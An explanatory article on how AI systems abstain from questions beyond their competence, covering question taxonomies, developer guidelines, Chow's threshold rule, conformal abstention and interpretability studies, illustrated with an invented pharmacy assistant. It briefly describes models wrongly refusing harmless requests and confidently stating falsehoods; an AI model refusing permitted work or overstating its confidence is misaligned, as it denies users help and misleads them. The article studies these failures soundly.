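# How AI systems decline questions beyond their competence: bounded scope and contradiction detection

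## What does it mean for an AI system to decline a question beyond its competence?

An AI system declines a question when it withholds a definite answer. Researchers call this abstention when the system declines because it lacks the knowledge, evidence or information to answer reliably. Research on abstention has grown with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models will answer almost any question, and their wrong answers are usually as well written as their right ones. This research examines how a system can recognise questions it should not answer and notice contradictions among its sources or its own statements, and what it should reply instead.

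### Fluent text and knowledge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on a vast amount of text and then on examples and ratings of good replies, which turn the text predictor into an assistant.

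Suppose someone asks a model for the year of a treaty. The model will reply with the most likely year given its training text, which is usually correct if the treaty appeared there often. If the treaty appeared once or never, the model can still give a year in an equally fluent sentence. Grammar and tone recur in billions of sentences, so the model learns them far more thoroughly than any one rare fact. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that the year is correct. A plausible falsehood that a model states as fact is called a hallucination.

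Saying that a model "knows" something is shorthand for saying that it reliably produces the correct answer, however the user words the question. A model generates "I don't know" the same way it generates any other text, so the phrase appears only where training has made it likely.

### Abstention and policy refusal

An AI system that says "I can't help with that" may be making either a policy refusal or an abstention. In a policy refusal, a rule stops the system from giving an answer it could otherwise give. For example, a chatbot that turns down a request for bomb-making instructions may well be able to supply them. In an abstention, the system has no reliable answer, so it could only guess even if no rule applied. More documents or better training can remove the need to abstain, but they don't lift a prohibition.

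Policy refusals can also be mistaken, for reasons unrelated to a lack of knowledge. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes how a model may reject the question "How to break into the car detailing business?" because it resembles a question about burglary.

Researchers do not always separate refusals for lack of competence from refusals on policy grounds. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes refusals on grounds of harm. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, uses the word more narrowly. It concentrates on questions that have no definite answer in the circumstances, and distinguishes these from refusals for reasons of policy, safety or copyright.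 The narrower definition is better for questions of competence, because counting both kinds of refusal together would make a heavily restricted model appear to recognise its limits when it had only followed its rules.

### Scope, competence and an invented assistant

A system's scope is the set of subjects, tasks and sources that its builders intend it to handle. Its competence is the set of questions it actually answers reliably. Builders can write down the scope quickly, but they have to test the system to find out its competence, which may be smaller or larger than the scope.

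An invented example makes the difference concrete. A pharmacy puts an assistant on its website to answer questions from the leaflets of the medicines it sells. For each question the software fetches the leaflets that seem relevant and places them in the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. This arrangement is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Two of the medicines are Pelzanol and Ostrivane, both made up. Six customers ask questions that the assistant should not simply answer:

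1. **Off the subject.** "How do I descale my coffee machine?"
2. **A fact the model never learned.** "Is the gelatin in Pelzanol capsules from pigs or from cows?" The manufacturer knows. The leaflet lists only "gelatin", and the model's training text had nothing on the point.
3. **A fact nobody knows.** "What does thirty years of Pelzanol do to the kidneys?" The medicine has been on sale for eight years.
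4. **Missing details.** "How much Pelzanol syrup should I give my daughter?" The leaflet gives the dose per kilogram of body weight, and the customer has not mentioned the girl's weight.
5. **A false premise.** "Why does Pelzanol have to stay in the fridge?" According to the leaflet it belongs at room temperature.
6. **Two leaflets that disagree.** "Can I take Pelzanol together with Ostrivane?" Pelzanol's leaflet permits the combination and Ostrivane's leaflet warns against it.

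The coffee-machine question is outside the assistant's scope but probably within its competence, since general-purpose models have seen a great deal of household advice. An assistant that declines it is therefore making a policy refusal, though a harmless one, because it withholds an answer it could give. Builders still have a good reason to limit scope. The pharmacy can check answers about its leaflets but not about everything else, so it relies on the scope rule because nobody has tested the assistant's competence on other topics.

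The gelatin question, by contrast, is the kind the pharmacy wants its assistant to handle, so a topic filter would let it through even though the assistant has no basis for an answer.

In the syrup example, the assistant's competence depends on the question and the information at hand, not on the topic. Once the customer adds "she weighs 18 kilograms", the same assistant can calculate the dose. Kirichenko and colleagues use a similar example, in which an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. They separate such questions from those with no known answer by asking whether further details would help. The missing weight would settle the dose, but nothing the customer could add would establish the effects of thirty years of Pelzanol.

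### How researchers sort the questions

Faeze Brahman and colleagues at Ai2 proposed a taxonomy in 2024 of requests with which a model should not simply comply. "Noncompliance" here is a wide term, running from flat refusal to a direct reply with a warning attached. As Ai2 describes it, the taxonomy has these groups:

- **Incomplete requests** rest on a false assumption or leave out something essential. Asked when George Orwell wrote "Tom Sawyer", a model should point out that he did not. Where a request lacks information, the model should ask for it or cover several possibilities.
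- **Unsupported requests** exceed what the model can do, for example because they concern events after its training data ends, or call for a drawing from a model that produces only text. The model should acknowledge the limit, and may answer the part that falls within it.
- **Indeterminate requests** have no single correct answer, as with "What's the best country?" The model should point this out, and it may then summarise several views.
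- **Humanizing requests** treat the model as a person: "What's it like for you being human?" Whether to go along depends on the product, since a role-playing service exists to do just that.
- **Unsafe requests** are the familiar ground of policy refusal.

The scheme is valuable because it covers more than the last group, on which safety work had concentrated. Incomplete and unsupported requests need different behaviour, and often a more helpful reply than a refusal.

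Wen and colleagues sort reasons for declining by whether they come from the question, the model or human values. The question may be ambiguous, lack context, involve conflicting knowledge or concern something no one could know. The model may be too likely to get this particular answer wrong. The human values category covers safety, privacy and fairness, as well as requests for the model's personal opinions. Policy refusal belongs almost entirely in this last category, while the other two concern competence.

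The survey also turns this into a formula. Write *x* for the question and *y* for the model's draft answer. Three functions return scores between 0 and 1: *a(x)* for how answerable the question is, *c(x, y)* for the model's confidence in the draft, and *h* for agreement with human values, judged on the question alone or on the question and draft together. A refusal function *r(x, y)* combines the scores. At *r* = 1 the system abstains fully, at *r* = 0 it returns the draft, and values in between stand for partial abstention:

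- *r* = 1 if any of *a*, *c* and *h* is 0;
- *r* = 0 if all of them are 1;
- *r* = *M(a, c, h)* in every other case.

The system's designer chooses *M*. Wen and colleagues mention weighted averages, logical operations and thresholds as candidates, and the choice matters a good deal. With invented scores for the syrup question, answerability is 0.1 because the weight is missing, confidence is 0.9 because the model has settled on "one 5 ml spoonful", a very common dose for children's syrups, and the values score is 1. If *M* is one minus the average of the scores, *r* is about 0.33 and the system largely gives the spoonful answer. If *M* is one minus the lowest score, *r* is 0.9 and the system holds back. The average lets high confidence offset low answerability, even though confidence cannot supply the missing weight.

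Under the formula, a system can score a question's answerability before the model writes anything, but it can score confidence only after the model has written a draft.

Kirichenko and colleagues group their test questions into six scenarios: answer unknown, false premise, stale (events since training may have changed the answer), subjective, underspecified context and underspecified intent. The table classifies the leaflet questions under all three schemes. The placements are approximate because none of the schemes was designed for a leaflet assistant.

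| Leaflet question | Ai2 | Wen and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | no clear place | no clear place | no clear place |
| Source of the gelatin | unsupported | the model | no clear place |
| Thirty years of use | indeterminate | the question | answer unknown |
| Syrup without a weight | incomplete | the question | underspecified context |
| Pelzanol in the fridge | incomplete | the question | false premise |
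| Leaflets that disagree | no clear place | the question | no clear place |

None of the schemes covers the coffee machine case, because they all describe general-purpose assistants, which have no narrow scope. Only the survey includes conflicting sources. Both gaps matter to anyone building a product like the pharmacy's, whose design consists of a fixed scope and a set of documents.

### The forms a decline can take

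A bare "I don't know" fits both the gelatin question and the thirty-year question, but serves neither customer fully. The customer who asked about gelatin could get the answer by writing to the manufacturer, but writing would not help the other customer. If the system gives its reason for declining ("the leaflet does not list the source" or "no one has studied use that long"), each customer can tell whether asking elsewhere could help.

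For the syrup, the natural reply is a clarifying question about the child's weight. The assistant can pair it with a partial answer, the dose per kilogram from the leaflet, so that a parent with scales can calculate the dose. The fridge question needs a correction, which declines the question as asked but still tells the customer what to do with the medicine. For the two leaflets, the assistant can report the disagreement, identify which leaflet gives which answer, and refer the customer to a pharmacist. The coffee-machine question needs little more than a referral.

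The line between declining and answering is less settled. The survey by Wen and colleagues lists five kinds of wording that mark an abstention: the model says it cannot assist, refutes the question, gives several perspectives without preferring one, answers cautiously with a disclaimer about risk, or withholds a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty. Clarifying questions and referrals are not listed separately. The survey counts "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, and Kirichenko and colleagues likewise accept caveats and partial answers. That seems too lenient for some uses, since a parent who reads "I can't be certain, but the usual dose is one spoonful" has in practice been told how much to give.

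A system that answers a different question without saying so has not declined. Wen and colleagues treat ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. In an example from Ai2, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was asked to draw a diagram of the human nervous system and produced a written description without mentioning that it could not draw. Declines are worded in so many ways that counting them takes judgement. Kirichenko and colleagues used a second language model to identify them, and its classifications were correct for 88% of a sample that people had labelled.

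### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 edition) includes calibrated uncertainty in its standard of honesty for Claude, the company's AI model. Claude should acknowledge a lack of knowledge where relevant and convey no more or less confidence than it has. Deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate someone, breach the same standard, so Claude has to decline plainly. Anthropic also does not treat silence as the safe choice, because it considers the risks of too much caution as real as those of harm.

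The constitution also allows an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on Claude, to limit Claude to the product's core use. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers do not take its remarks as an authoritative forecast of delays. Whatever the restriction, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere. If the operator's instructions do not address a topic, Claude should generally help when doing so fits the spirit of those instructions, so operators should state which topics they want it to decline.

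OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision on 29 October asks models to be transparent about what they do and do not know, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

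OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes root-level rules from defaults, and lets users or developers override the weakest of these, the guidelines. The instruction to express uncertainty was a guideline in the February 2025 edition, so a developer could ask for answers without hedging. The blogger thezvi discusses that edition in detail in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

The 2025 editions also ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that OpenAI adjusted some behavioural defaults in October 2026, so the ranking is safest to cite as the company's position in 2025. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. That difference determines how sure a system should be before it answers, and it is far greater for a question about a child's medication dose than for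 one about a coffee machine.

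## When is declining better than answering?

Assigning scores to OpenAI's ranking of correct, missing and wrong answers turns it into a decision rule. The usual scheme awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining, and subtracts an error penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer. If a system has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

Declining scores 0, so answering is better whenever *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) is above 0. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, and the system should answer when

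*p* > *t*, with *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls *t* the correctness threshold and describes an equivalent scheme with no penalty, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns *t* and an error earns 0. Telling a system that an error loses 3 points should lead to the same decisions as telling it that declining earns 75% credit.

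For the pharmacy's assistant, a wrong tip about the coffee machine might deserve a penalty *L* below 1, while a wrong dose for a child might deserve 99, which puts the threshold for answering at 0.99. If the customer loses *d* points when the assistant declines, because she has to ring the pharmacist, the threshold falls to (*L* − *d*)/(1 + *L*).

C. K. Chow derived the rule long before language models, for machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical problem, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the design with the lowest expected loss. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, credit Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 with the general result that the machine should reject an input whenever the probability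 of its most likely reading falls below a threshold, which is determined by the weight given to errors relative to rejections.

Hellman and Raviv also prove a limit on how often such a machine rejects. Every rejected input has a chance of error above 1 − *t*, so the share of inputs rejected is at most the machine's error rate when it answers everything, divided by 1 − *t*. If a system's probabilities are accurate and it would be wrong 5% of the time when answering everything, it will decline at most 20% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

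### Ten questions and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose a system faces ten questions, and its true probabilities of answering them correctly are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the expected scores at four penalties. Answering a question exactly at the threshold has an expected score of 0, and the table counts such a question as declined.

| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Questions answered | Expected score under the rule | Expected score if it answers all ten |
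|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 2.2 | −5.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −27.5 |

If errors carry no penalty, the system should answer every question, since even the one it has a 0.2 chance of getting right adds 0.2 points on average. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks grade this way. If each error loses 3 points, the system should answer only the first four questions. It can then expect 3.55 correct answers and 0.45 errors, for a score of 3.55 − 3 × 0.45 = 2.2 points. If it answers all ten, it can expect 6.25 correct answers and 3.75 errors, for a score of 6.25 − 3 × 3.75 = −5 points.

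Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Answering the four best questions gives 40% coverage and a selective risk of 0.45/4, or 11.25%. Answering all ten gives 100% coverage and a selective risk of 37.5%. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, the system answers more questions, and selective risk rises from 5% at 10% coverage to 15% at 50% and 23.6% at 70%. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which later authors credit to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener's 2010 work on selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer.

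The risk-coverage curve is useful when nobody can specify a penalty. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is very hard to quantify how bad a handover is compared with a driving error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways around this. A builder can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk.

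A risk target does not lead to the same choices as a penalty, however. With a 15% limit on average risk, the system in the example may answer five questions. The fifth has a 30% chance of error, but the other four are safe enough to keep the average within the limit. At a penalty of 3, that fifth answer loses 0.2 points on average, so declining is better. Where a single error can do serious harm, a limit on average risk is a poor substitute for a penalty.

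### Ranking and calibration

The rule assumes that *p* is known. In practice, the system has a confidence score, which may come from the model's word probabilities, its stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers. For the threshold to work, questions the system is more likely to answer correctly must get higher scores, and the scores must match the observed frequency of correct answers.

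If the scores don't indicate which answers are right, any four questions the system selects will have the same expected error rate as all ten, so the risk-coverage curve is flat at 37.5%. With a penalty of 3, four answers chosen at random have an expected score of −2, and changing the threshold cannot make the expected score positive.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments show how much the ranking matters. They took one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tried two confidence scores for ranking its guesses. One was the network's highest output value, and the other measured how much the output varied when they switched off random parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when they ranked the guesses by output value and above 20% when they ranked the same guesses by variation.

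Overconfidence can make a system answer too many questions even when it ranks them perfectly. Suppose the system reports only half the doubt it should, so that a true probability of 0.8 becomes a score of 0.9. The ten scores are now 0.975, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answers six questions instead of four. The expected total is 3.7 points according to its scores but 1.4 according to the true probabilities, and selective risk is 19.2%. If the system reported only a third of its doubt, it would answer nine questions and lose 2.8 points on average.

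Underconfidence loses fewer points than overconfidence in this example. A system that reported twice the proper doubt would answer three questions and expect 2.0 points, 0.2 below the ideal. The difference depends on the penalty. When an error loses three times as many points as a correct answer earns, answering a question that should be declined tends to lose more than declining one that should be answered.

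Because the overconfident system still ranks the questions correctly, its builder can fix the problem by raising the threshold to 0.875, the score the system reports when the true probability is 0.75. This restores the original four answers. One new threshold is not enough if the distortion varies by subject. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A pharmacy assistant that is more overconfident about doses than about storage might also need a stricter threshold for doses.

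### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A builder can find a suitable threshold by testing the system on a calibration set, which is a set of questions with known answers. Choosing the threshold that gave an acceptable error rate in the test is risky, because the system may by chance have done better on those questions than it will on others. Selective classification and conformal methods both add a margin to allow for this, though they guarantee different quantities.

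Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure starts from a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target *r* for selective risk and a small probability *δ* that the guarantee will fail. It then runs as follows:

1. Sort the labelled examples by confidence.
2. Take the score in the middle of the list as a trial threshold, and count the errors among the examples at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk, namely the error rate at which so few errors would be very unlikely.
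4. If the bound is below *r*, try a lower threshold, which allows more answers. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, and report the final threshold together with its bound.

A system that answers a hundred questions without an error may still have a true error rate above zero, since one that errs 3% of the time would do the same about once in twenty attempts. With one trial threshold and *δ* at 5%, the bound on the error rate is therefore about 3%. The full procedure tries several thresholds, and Geifman and El-Yaniv divide *δ* among them so that trying more than one does not weaken the guarantee.

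They tested the method on image classification with *δ* at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, a target of 1% error left 79% coverage, and the measured error on fresh images was 0.92%. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred categories and a network that made many more mistakes, a target of 2% left only 21% coverage. A weak classifier can meet a strict target only by declining most of the time, so a guarantee cannot make it useful.

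The search by repeated halving can also end on a threshold that misses the target, because it relies on selective risk falling steadily as the threshold rises. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that this does not always happen. If two of ten answers are wrong and a higher threshold removes one of the correct ones, the error rate rises from 20% to 22%. A builder should check the accompanying bound before relying on the threshold.

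### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid this problem by counting wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Raising the threshold can only remove wrong answers, so this risk never rises. They then apply conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses a calibration set to choose the threshold without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

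Suppose the pharmacy wants its assistant to give wrong answers to at most 5% of customers' questions. The procedure has these steps:

1. Collect 99 customer questions, and have a pharmacist write the correct answers.
2. Have the model answer each question once in its most probable wording and ten more times with some randomness. The confidence score is the number of extra answers, from 0 to 10, that agree with the main one.
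3. Mark each main answer right or wrong.
4. For every possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the assistant would have given.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1)/(99 + 1) is no more than 5%.

At most four wrong answers are acceptable here. If a threshold of 7 lets through 70 answers, four of them wrong, and a threshold of 6 lets through 78, seven of them wrong, the assistant should use 7. In general, with *n* calibration questions and a risk limit *α*, the requirement is (wrong answers + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*. The extra 1 counts the next customer's question as a wrong answer. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold can satisfy a 5% limit, even if the assistant makes no errors.

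The ten-question example shows how this limit differs from one on selective risk. When the system answers four questions, its expected 0.45 errors are 4.5% of all ten questions, which meets a 5% limit, but 11.25% of the four answers. Customers see only the answers, so a pharmacy that advertised "at most 5% errors" on this basis would mislead them.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues examine stricter versions that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but need a larger margin. With 1,000 calibration questions, the simplest of these adds 3.9 percentage points to the measured risk, while the conformal formula adds about 0.1. More refined versions come close to the conformal method when the calibration set is large.

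A test of the approach used Google's Gemini Pro on 4,000 scheduling puzzles, which ask when a person could have been somewhere. With an error limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the model using one version of the agreement score answered 8.2% of test questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. Results were erratic with small calibration sets. Average abstention was 10% with ten calibration questions, 50% with fifteen and 12% with twenty, largely because the formula allows no errors among ten or fifteen questions but one among twenty.

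On these puzzles, where the answers were often long, agreement among answers gave a better trade-off than the model's word probabilities. On short trivia questions, the two methods did about equally well. Neither can catch an error that the model repeats every time.

The measured error rates are also somewhat uncertain, because Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a model to judge whether answers to the puzzles matched the reference. They checked a hundred of these judgements by hand and set the judge's threshold so that the measured error rate should be, on average, no more than 5 percentage points below the true one. The true rate could therefore exceed the 10% limit even though the measured rate was 8.2%. A statistical guarantee applies to errors as the calibration labels define them, so mistaken labels weaken it.

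### When live questions differ from the calibration set

Both procedures assume that the calibration questions and the live questions come from the same source. Conformal methods require the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and live questions is equally likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume independent draws from a single distribution. A pharmacy breaks both assumptions when it starts selling a new medicine, or when it calibrates on questions written by its staff and then opens the assistant to customers who word things differently.

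Sometimes only the mix of questions changes. Suppose every live question resembles the fourth in the example, with a true probability of 0.8 of being answered correctly. The system still answers at a threshold of 0.75, but selective risk rises from 11.25% to 20%, and errors as a share of all questions rise from 4.5% to 20%. Any guarantee based on the old mix no longer holds. The penalty rule still works, because at a penalty of 3 each answer earns 0.2 points on average.

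The damage is greater when the same score no longer indicates the same accuracy. If the model has learned a common misconception about the new medicine, it may give the same wrong answer eleven times and receive a perfect agreement score. A score of 10 that meant 95% accuracy on the old leaflets might mean 50% on the new one. Both the guarantee and the penalty rule then lead the system to answer when it should decline.

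The basic remedy is to sample new live questions, have experts label them and set the threshold again. If only the mix of questions has changed, the builder can instead give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble current traffic. Weighting cannot help with a subject missing from the calibration set, because there are no results to weight.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) lists the transfer of thresholds between datasets and subjects as an unresolved problem. It also notes that companies may change a hosted model without publishing a new version number, which could make an old threshold unsuitable even if customers ask the same questions.

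### Chain-of-Self-Questioning

Şenol's own method, Chain-of-Self-Questioning, tries to control risk through prompts alone, without a statistical guarantee. The model first lists the pieces of information it needs to answer a question, then rates its support for each from 0 to 1. In the main version, called Grounded, the software averages the ratings and lets the model answer only if the average reaches a threshold. The final prompt includes only the pieces that passed the check.

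In the pharmacy example, the pieces needed to answer the syrup question might be the dose per kilogram, the strength of the syrup and the girl's weight, rated 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1. The average is 0.67, so the Grounded version would decline at a threshold of 0.9 but answer at 0.6, even though the weight is missing. Another version, Adaptive, also requires every essential piece to score at least 0.4, so it would decline at either threshold. A third, Critical, averages only the essential pieces.

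Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and compared the results with those from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which the models had to answer every question.

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Grounded version, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 87.6% |
| Correct among answers given | 86.9% | 89.7% |
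| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 13.1% | 8.9% |

Wrong answers fell for all eleven models, but partly because the models answered fewer questions. Declining the same number of questions at random would have cut the average rate of wrong answers from 13.1% to about 11.5%. The further drop of 2.6 points is a better measure of what self-questioning contributed. The study did not test a simpler way of declining, such as inviting the model to say "I don't know", so it is unclear whether the extra steps are worthwhile. The Grounded version takes three prompts per question instead of one.

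Şenol also found that step-by-step reasoning had correctly answered, on average, 68.7% of the questions that the Grounded version declined. Under the penalty rule, declining those questions raises the score only if the penalty for an error exceeds 0.687/0.313, or about 2.2 points. At a penalty of 3, the Grounded version would score about 52 points per hundred questions, against 48 for step-by-step reasoning. At a penalty of 1, it would score about 70 against 74, so a builder would do better to let the model answer when errors do little harm.

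The threshold gives only coarse control over coverage. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced average coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the models' ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Coverage dropped noticeably only at 0.9. The baseline results also call for caution, because eight of the eleven models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when asked directly. Models of such different ability would not normally score so alike, which suggests that something in the test limited their scores.

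A second experiment tested five of the models on 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The Grounded version at 0.9 answered 83% of the questions and reduced wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions. Of the answers it gave, 33% were wrong, compared with about 10% on TruthfulQA at the same threshold. The two tests differ in format and marking as well as subject, but a builder who chose 0.9 from the TruthfulQA results would have badly underestimated the error rate on these search queries.

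## Can a language model tell that it does not know?

The threshold rule is useful only if a system can estimate its own chance of being right. When the customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether the gelatin in Pelzanol capsules comes from pigs or cows, the model's internal activity may differ from its activity on a question it can answer, which would be a signal that it does not know. That signal may or may not make the model more likely to decline. If the customer asks how sure the assistant is, its stated confidence may or may not reflect the signal. Researchers use different methods to test for the signal, its effect on the output and the accuracy of the stated confidence, and success on one test does not guarantee success on the others.

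Early work concentrated on models' estimates of whether their own answers were correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer questions, then showed them their own answers and asked whether each was true or false. The models usually gave "True" a higher probability when the answer was correct, especially the larger models. This probability was more informative when a model saw several of its own attempts before judging one of them.

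The same team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The predicted probability rose when the prompt included a document with relevant information, as it should. The predictions were less well calibrated on types of question not included in the training. Since the prediction needed extra training, the result shows that a model has usable information about its own competence, but not that a model without that training uses it when deciding whether to answer.

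*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can tell that they do not know an answer, using 18 models up to the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered a difficult science or general-knowledge question and then said "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knew how to solve it. A model scored a point for a correct answer followed by "Yes" or a wrong answer followed by "No". Most of the models scored well below human participants in the wider category of self-awareness, which includes this test.

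Under this scoring, a model that gets 10% of the questions right can score 90% by saying "No" every time, without distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. The human comparison is indirect because the self-awareness category includes recognising one's own writing, for which the researchers set the human score at 100%.

### What a probe measures

Researchers can also look for signs of ignorance without asking the model whether it knows the answer. As a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the question or answer from these activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many answerable and unanswerable questions, record the activations at a chosen layer, and find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. They then test the probe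 on new questions.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also rely on a shortcut, such as detecting the future tense when most of the unanswerable questions concern the future. Testing the probe on a different kind of unanswerable question helps rule out such shortcuts. To find out whether the information affects the answer, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

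### Familiar names and the default to decline

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, most of them inactive on any given text. Some features became active at the names of films, cities, songs and sports players that the model could recall facts about. Others became active at names it could recall nothing about.

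The team then switched these features on artificially. Activating the "unknown" feature tended to make the chat model decline questions it could normally answer about people, while activating the "known" feature tended to make it invent facts about unfamiliar people. The features therefore affect the model's behavior, though they respond to the name and not to the particular fact the user wants.

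*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team traced how features influence one another between a prompt and the next token, and found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. The model says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, because nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features.

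Declining therefore depends on the subject being unfamiliar, so a model may answer wrongly when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. According to the team, his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. The model could make the same mistake with the pharmacy's gelatin question if the medicine is famous, because it may have seen the medicine's name thousands of times but never the source of its gelatin.

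The Anthropic team checked parts of this account by strengthening or suppressing the features and watching the answer change. The tracing relies on a simplified replacement for the model, and it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The work is good evidence for a mechanism behind some hallucinations in one model, but little evidence of how common that mechanism is.

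### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Models often answer a question even when they carry signals that it is unanswerable. To find out why, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. Their questions either had no definite answer, came with a passage that lacked the answer, or required several documents, one of which was missing.

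They measured each model's leaning just before it wrote its first token, using the scores from which the model calculates its token probabilities. Some tokens begin a phrase such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and the researchers counted all the others as the beginning of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token.

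The model leans towards answering when Δ is 0 or more. The sign of Δ matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases. Δ distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so it did respond to missing information. But Δ was still 0 or above for 11% to 41% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

The model's components add their outputs to a running total, so researchers can divide Δ into the contribution from each one. In a made-up example, the early layers add 6 points in favour of answering and the late layers subtract 4. The margin is 2, so the model answers, even though its late layers reacted to the missing information.

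Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter by giving each one a dial that runs from off to fully on. They trained the dials to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure to turn every dial first up and then down. The components whose dials resisted this pressure form the circuit, a median of 5.2% of the total. The components the team labels commitment-promoting tend to be in earlier layers than those it labels abstention-promoting. Even when a model correctly declined, its running total favoured an answer until about 80% of the way through the layers.

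Amplifying each group by up to three times changed the models' decisions as the labels predict:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplification made the models more or less willing to answer, but it did not help them choose which questions to decline. When the abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions, while a tenfold boost to the other group almost eliminated unnecessary declines. Changes of that size overwhelm the rest of the model's activity, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

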